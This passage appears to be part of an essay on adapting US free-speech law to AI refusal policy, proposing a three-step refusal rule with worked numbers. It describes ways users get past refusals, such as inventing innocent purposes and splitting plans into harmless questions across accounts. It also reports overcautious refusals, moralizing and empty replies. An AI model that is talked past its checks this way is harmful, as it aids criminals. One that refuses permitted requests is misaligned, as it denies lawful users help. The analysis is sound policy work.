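| Test | State of mind | Timing | Likelihood | Specificity | Severity | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg* | Intent to cause lawless action | Imminent | Likely | Abstract teaching is safe | No minimum | No separate rule |
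| *Rice* | Purpose of helping crime | No limit | No separate rule | Detailed instructions count heavily | No stated minimum | A narrow, targeted audience counts against the publisher |
| § 842(p) | Intent, or knowledge of the recipient's plan | No limit | No attack needed | Any information on making or using the weapon | Federal crimes of violence | The public or one person; knowledge must concern a particular person |
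| *Progressive* | "Reason to believe" in harm to the country | Called immediate | A possibility was enough | Technical details | Nuclear war | The public |
| *Taamneh* | Conscious, culpable participation | No limit | The attack had happened | A close link to the attack matters | International terrorism | Users whom the platforms treated alike |
| Volokh | Knowledge, but only for the known-listener condition | No limit | Likely criminal use, for known listeners | Substantial help | Tens of thousands of deaths, for the extreme-harm condition | A few known people, or the public |

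None of these tests would let a court punish a speaker merely because some unknown person might use the information for an ordinary crime. *Braun*, the "gun for hire" case, came closest, but even there the danger had to be clear from the advertisement's wording.

The tests differ most in what can make up for a missing element. In *Rice*, purpose made up for the long delay. Under § 842(p), knowledge of the recipient's plan can replace purpose. In *Progressive*, the size of the harm made up for the lack of both purpose and knowledge. A refusal rule can work the same way, with strong evidence on one factor compensating for weak evidence on another.

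### Whether to borrow the tests at all

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should make much more use of law. Legislators and judges work largely in public, give reasons, and see their rules tested in real disputes, while companies write their models' rules with little outside input. The law also contains far more worked examples. Luttig and Volokh disagreed about whether *Hit Man* had lawful readers, and they did so in print, where anyone can check their arguments. An AI company's staff may have argued just as well about lock-picking, but outsiders rarely get to read such arguments.

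The courts' caution is also worth adopting. Judges in these cases repeatedly considered the textbooks, novels and news reports that a careless ruling might suppress. A company gets terrible publicity if its model helps a murderer and almost none if it refuses a novelist, so its staff would benefit from the same habit of considering legitimate users.

Courts also have ways to stop people from reading the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including appeals, precedent, and standard principles for reading statutes, and finds little like them in AI training. In one of its examples, GPT-4 played a robot running an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When it was told of a deadly virus outside, it locked a couple in the elevator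 for their own safety, but it later let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

He and colleagues tried rewriting ambiguous rules and adding instructions on how to interpret them, using 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Each change made a panel of AI judges agree more often. The judges could still all be wrong, for example by refusing the novelist, but a developer can hardly correct a rule that its model interprets differently each time.

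There are good objections to borrowing the tests. Free speech law limits punishment, and courts let some dangerous speakers go free so that fear of prison doesn't silence lawful ones. A user who gets a refusal loses only one answer and can look elsewhere, so a threshold designed to prevent wrongful convictions is probably too lenient for a model. The law also doesn't cover every undesirable output. Safety testers often try to make models produce hate speech or weapon recipes, and *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* points out that some of these outputs are not necessarily grounds for legal action.

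Courts also usually judge one speaker after a harm has happened, whereas a developer sets a policy for millions of future conversations.

The last objection is that the tests are American and chatbots have users everywhere. Kolt and colleagues admit that it is unclear whose law a model should follow, since the user, the developer and the servers may all be in different countries. They also warn that intent is awkward to apply to AI, and that obeying every law would sometimes be wrong, as with laws that support slavery. They call legal compliance a "lower bound" for good behavior and say that other standards have to be added to it.

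A refusal jails nobody, but it can still limit what the public learns if a few companies answer a large share of people's questions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that First Amendment doctrine emphasizes the rights of listeners as well as speakers, because free speech is supposed to serve democracy. If the leading chatbots all refuse to explain how people make untraceable guns, voters learn no more about the subject from them than they would under a government ban. Kolt and colleagues worry more generally that AI companies could exercise arbitrary power over their users, as social media platforms can.

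But people can still go to a library, and librarians won't be fined for helping them. The reply is a good reason for companies to publish their refusal rules, explain them, and keep them narrow, but not to adopt *Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement for instructions, which suits instructions badly even in court. A developer should take the factors and the caution from the cases but set its own thresholds.

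### A rule in three steps

A model could handle a potentially dangerous request as follows:

1. Decline any request for help designing, making or using a weapon that could kill tens of thousands of people in one incident, whatever the user says about it.
2. If a careful reader of the conversation would see a real chance that the user is planning a serious crime, decline anything that would further the plan.
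3. Otherwise, compare the expected harm of each possible answer with its value to lawful askers, and give the answer that does the most good on balance.

For the comparison in step 3, the net value of an answer, per person who asks, is

(1 − *p*)*B* − *p* × *a* × *S*.

Here *p* is again the chance of misuse, and *B* is the value to a lawful asker. The extra harm *H* from the arithmetic of over-refusal is now split into the added contribution *a*, which is how much the answer raises the chance that a crime succeeds, and the severity *S*, which is the loss if it does. This helps because people often argue about one while thinking of the other. For example, when someone says "it's already in the library", which is a point about *a*, the reply may be "but people could die", which is about *S*.

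A refusal has a net value of zero, so any answer with a positive net value is better than refusing. A partial answer is usually worth a little less to lawful users than a full one, but it may help criminals much less. A partial answer that keeps most of the value to lawful users will often be the best choice.

The first two steps cover requests where the calculation would be unreliable, such as help with a biological weapon, or unnecessary, such as help for someone who has said they plan to commit murder. Step 2 does not apply to petty offenses, such as sneaking popcorn into a cinema.

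*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar comparison for computer security requests. Experts rate each request on five properties: how much of an attack the model would carry out, how harmful the attack could be, how much technical skill the answer supplies, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. The first and third together give an estimate of *a*. An answer adds more if producing it takes expert skill than if the user could find it with a quick search.

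They also suggest considering several crimes that the same answer might support, then using either the average or the worst case. The average seems better for ordinary requests. Almost any fact can contribute to some terrible crime through a long enough chain of events, so a model that relied on the worst case would refuse far too much.

Volokh's doubt that courts can estimate the probability of a nuclear or biological attack supports a fixed limit in step 1. It has less force against step 3, where a rough guess is often good enough.

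### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot how thieves defeat a common type of keyless car lock. All the figures below are invented:

- A full answer, with a working method, is worth $5 to each lawful asker. A partial answer, which explains the weakness and how owners can protect their cars, is worth $4.50.
- A full answer raises a thief's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and a partial answer raises it by 1 point.
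- Each successful theft does $20,000 of harm.

If one asker in 1,000 is a thief, there are 100 thieves and 99,900 lawful askers. A full answer brings $499,500 of benefit and $200,000 of expected harm, a net value of $299,500. A partial answer brings $449,550 of benefit and $20,000 of expected harm, a net value of $429,550. The partial answer is best, and either answer is better than refusing.

The table shows what happens when the misuse rate or the severity changes, with net values rounded to two significant figures.

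| Share of thieves | Harm per success | Full answer | Partial answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | +$500,000 | +$450,000 | Full answer |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | +$300,000 | +$430,000 | Partial answer |
| 1 in 100 | $20,000 | −$1.5 million | +$250,000 | Partial answer |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | −$9.5 million | −$550,000 | Refusal |

The last row would apply if the same weakness opened front doors and one in ten successful break-ins led to a death, with each death counted as a $10 million loss. Even then, the model could tell owners which locks are safer, since that would hardly help a burglar.

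If each theft costs $20,000, the full answer is best when fewer than about one asker in 3,600 is a thief, refusing is best when more than about one in 45 is, and the partial answer is best in between. A developer could therefore estimate a misuse rate several times too high or too low and still choose correctly.

The 1-point increase in a thief's chance from the partial answer is the least certain figure. Uppaal and colleagues found in their tests that general answers were often unsafe. If the increase were 9 points, the partial answer would be worse than the full answer when one asker in 1,000 is a thief, because it would help thieves almost as much and owners slightly less. Developers should have experts test partial answers instead of assuming that leaving out the steps makes an answer safe.

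Multiplying likelihood by severity can also hide important differences between models. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, calculates expected harm by multiplying how often a model answers by how severe its answers are. On a set of dual-use technical questions, the old model GPT-3.5 answered everything, with an average severity of 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers, but the ones it gave had an average severity of 77.1. Their expected harm was nearly the same, at 69.6 and 69.0. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably more useful to a determined criminal, since he can reword a question that fails and still get the more dangerous answers.

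### Six sample requests

The next table applies four legal tests and the stepwise rule to six types of request. The legal columns show the result if a person, rather than a model, gave a full answer. "Protected" means the First Amendment would probably prevent punishment under that test.

| Request | *Brandenburg* | *Rice* | § 842(p) | Volokh's conditions | Stepwise rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
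| Lock-picking for a hobby | Protected | Protected | Not covered | Protected | Full answer |
| Poison in a novel | Protected | Probably protected | No offense | Protected | Partial answer |
| Explosives chemistry for a class | Protected | Protected | No offense | Protected | Explanation without a recipe |
| The same question after a threat | Probably protected | Unclear | Probably an offense | Unprotected if the help is substantial | Refusal |
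| Avoiding police detection | Protected | Depends on purpose and detail | Usually not covered | Protected, unless the speaker knows the listener is probably a criminal | Depends on what the user would hide |
| Mass-casualty pathogen | Protected | Depends on purpose | No offense without a criminal intent or a known plan | Unprotected | Refusal |

Under all the tests, the model should answer the hobbyist, who wants to open locks he owns and could learn how from books. If one in 1,000 people who make this request is a burglar, a burglary does $3,000 of harm, and the answer raises the burglar's chance of success by one percentage point, the expected harm is 3 cents per person. The hobbyist's enjoyment is surely worth more than that.

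The novelist wants a poison that a doctor would overlook. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a casebook edition of the *Hit Man* ruling, Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) ask students whether detailed instructions would be treated differently if they were part of a dramatic narrative. Luttig's opinion suggests that they usually would, because a novelist has some purpose other than helping criminals.

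Volokh came close to allowing a restriction on exact criminal details in entertainment. He reasoned that although entertainment often comments on serious matters, a novel's themes may not depend on such details. He decided against a special rule because it would prevent few crimes and make authors too cautious.

The stepwise rule is stricter about exact details. If one asker in 10,000 is a real poisoner and a precise method raises his chance of killing by 10 percentage points, the expected harm is $100 per asker. A precise dose is probably worth less than that to a novelist, whose readers won't check it. The model can leave out the dose and still describe the symptoms, explain why the doctor suspects an ordinary illness, and help plan how the detective works it out. It can also state familiar facts, such as that cyanide is poisonous. Volokh's worry about cautious authors is much weaker here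 too, because the model is leaving out one detail, not banning a book.

For the chemistry class, a user asks why some compounds explode and others only burn. A related problem in the casebook is whether someone who teaches another person to build a pipe bomb while blowing up tree stumps in a field is liable if the student later injures someone with one. Under § 842(p), the teacher commits no offense unless he intended a violent crime or knew the student was planning one. When the Senate debated an early version of the law, Senator Hatch similarly said that many people in the explosives industry legitimately teach others to make and use explosives. The Congressional Research Service quotes his remarks.

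The model should explain the chemistry fully, including why accidents happen. It should leave out quantities and assembly instructions, which the lesson doesn't need. A demolition company does need some of that detail, but it can train its workers in person, where the trainer knows who they are.

Suppose the user first writes that he wants to blow up his old school, and then asks the same chemistry question. *Brandenburg* would probably protect a person who answered, because explaining a reaction doesn't urge anyone to act and the attack might be months away. Under *Rice* the result is unclear, because the person might know about the plan without wanting it to succeed, and ordinary aiding and abetting also requires that somebody commit the crime. The knowledge offense in the bomb-making law doesn't require either of these things, so the person has probably committed it as soon as he explains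 how to make the explosive.

Volokh's condition for known listeners is also met, but his rule covers only speech that substantially facilitates a crime, and a textbook account of why compounds explode might not help enough to count. Under the stepwise rule, the model still refuses, because a user who has made that threat has very little lawful need for the account at that moment. The model should respond to the threat and try to talk him out of it. It can still explain the chemistry to students who have made no threat.

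A request about avoiding police detection is hard to classify because much depends on what the user wants to hide. Volokh's known-listener condition expressly covers helping someone escape punishment. But he also notes that knowing how the police operate lets law-abiding people monitor police misconduct. A protester who asks how the police use phone location data should get a full answer. If a user says he has just beaten someone and asks how to remove the evidence, step 2 requires a refusal.

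A user who gives no context and asks how criminals avoid leaving traces falls between these. *Brandenburg* would protect a full answer, and § 842(p) wouldn't apply unless the question concerned a bombing or a similar attack. Under step 3, the best response is probably to describe what investigators look for and how they solve cases, without giving a checklist for evading detection. This gives crime fans and novelists most of what they want.

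The tests differ most on the pathogen request. Suppose a user asks, without giving a reason, how to make a disease-causing organism spread more easily among people. *Brandenburg* would protect the answer because it doesn't urge anyone to act. In *Rice*, Luttig warned that absolute protection would let people publish plans for poisoning a city's water supply, but the publisher in his example admitted wanting to help the poisoners. Someone who answered out of scientific enthusiasm might therefore escape liability under *Rice*.

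The bomb-making law covers biological weapons, but it still requires a criminal intent or a known plan. Its term "weapon of mass destruction" is no guide to where step 1 should begin, because the definitions that the Congressional Research Service reprints include a grenade. Only step 1 and Volokh's condition for extreme harm base the decision on the scale of the harm alone. Deciding this way burdens honest virologists, who would need a separate service that checks who they are.

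### Lies about purpose

The easiest way to defeat step 2 is to leave the plan unmentioned or invent a good reason for the request. Linder and colleagues show how well this can work. They wrote two requests, identical except for their opening words, for an AI agent to collect files with password-like names from a cloud storage account and erase the activity logs. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other.

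Linder and colleagues conclude that refusals should depend on a request's technical content, not the user's stated purpose. This is right when the user claims an innocent purpose. Their experts judged that complying would carry out the core of a theft, and that defenders would seldom need the help and few legitimate users would ask for it. Under step 3, those judgments justify refusing both versions, or at least requiring proof that the user controls the account.

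But their argument doesn't justify ignoring an admission, which is much better evidence than a denial.

An innocent explanation can make it more likely that the asker plans misuse. Suppose one asker in 1,000 is a criminal, 60% of the criminals claim to work in security, and 30% of the other askers truthfully say the same. Someone who makes the claim then has about a one in 500 chance of being a criminal, twice the original rate. The claim should make a model more willing to help only if a larger share of lawful users than of criminals make it, or if the developer can check it.

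A criminal may get help by giving a false identity, just as they may by giving a false purpose. Wang and colleagues found gaps by age and race in other models and also examined DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to help with illicit requests from users in groups it portrayed as less warm or less competent.

### False alarms

A model that refuses requests based on signs of danger will sometimes accuse innocent people. For example, a woman who asks how a stalker could get into her apartment may sound like someone planning a break-in. If the model refuses to answer, how it words the refusal will matter to her almost as much as being refused.

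Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, examined refusals by 16 models across 14 categories of harm. Most of the refusals were explicit and strongly moralizing. The models softened them mainly by offering safer alternatives, with little regard for how the user might feel. Li and colleagues warn that such refusals can shame or provoke people on sensitive subjects. Offering an alternative is still a good habit, because it gives the woman something useful, such as advice on securing her door. The moralizing doesn't help her and is unlikely to reform a burglar.

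Some models give no reason for failing to answer. *FUSE* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed to answer 23% of the dual-use questions in its tests. It refused in words on 3.5% of the questions and returned empty replies on the other 19.5%. A lawful user who gets an empty reply can't tell whether the model refused or the software failed, so she doesn't know whether to explain herself or try again.

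Developers can measure these differences. A grading prompt in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores replies from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for a reply that scolds the user, ends the conversation, or refuses even safe questions related to the request. A partial answer or a useful alternative scores 2. If a model is unsure and wrongly withholds a direct answer from the woman who asked about stalkers, she loses much less from a reply that scores 2 than from one that scores 5.

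### Plans split into harmless questions

A criminal can divide a plan into questions that each look innocent. Linder and colleagues admit that rating one request at a time can't catch this. They cite the GTG-1002 cyberattack, in which requests that each contributed little added up to a serious attack.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose a crime requires eight pieces of information, the planner has none of them, and the crime fails if any piece is missing. The first seven answers don't raise his chance of success, and the eighth makes the crime possible. A model that calculates *a* for each message separately will rate the first seven harmless. If it no longer has access to them when the eighth arrives, it may rate that one harmless too.

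The model should therefore consider what the user could do with everything it has told him so far. It should also reconsider *p*, since few lawful people will ask all eight questions. It doesn't have to refuse all eight, because withholding one essential piece is enough to stop the plan if he can't get it elsewhere. The best piece to withhold is one that lawful users seldom need and that is hard to find elsewhere. For a chemical weapon, that would more often be the solution to a specific production problem, and rarely a basic fact about chemistry.

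A planner can get around this by splitting his questions across several accounts or several companies' models. A developer can look for related requests across its own accounts, but it can't see its competitors' conversations or what the user has read in a library. It could refuse every question that might be part of a dangerous plan, but that would include most basic chemistry. For ordinary crimes, it is better to let some of these plans succeed than to refuse all the students who ask the same questions.
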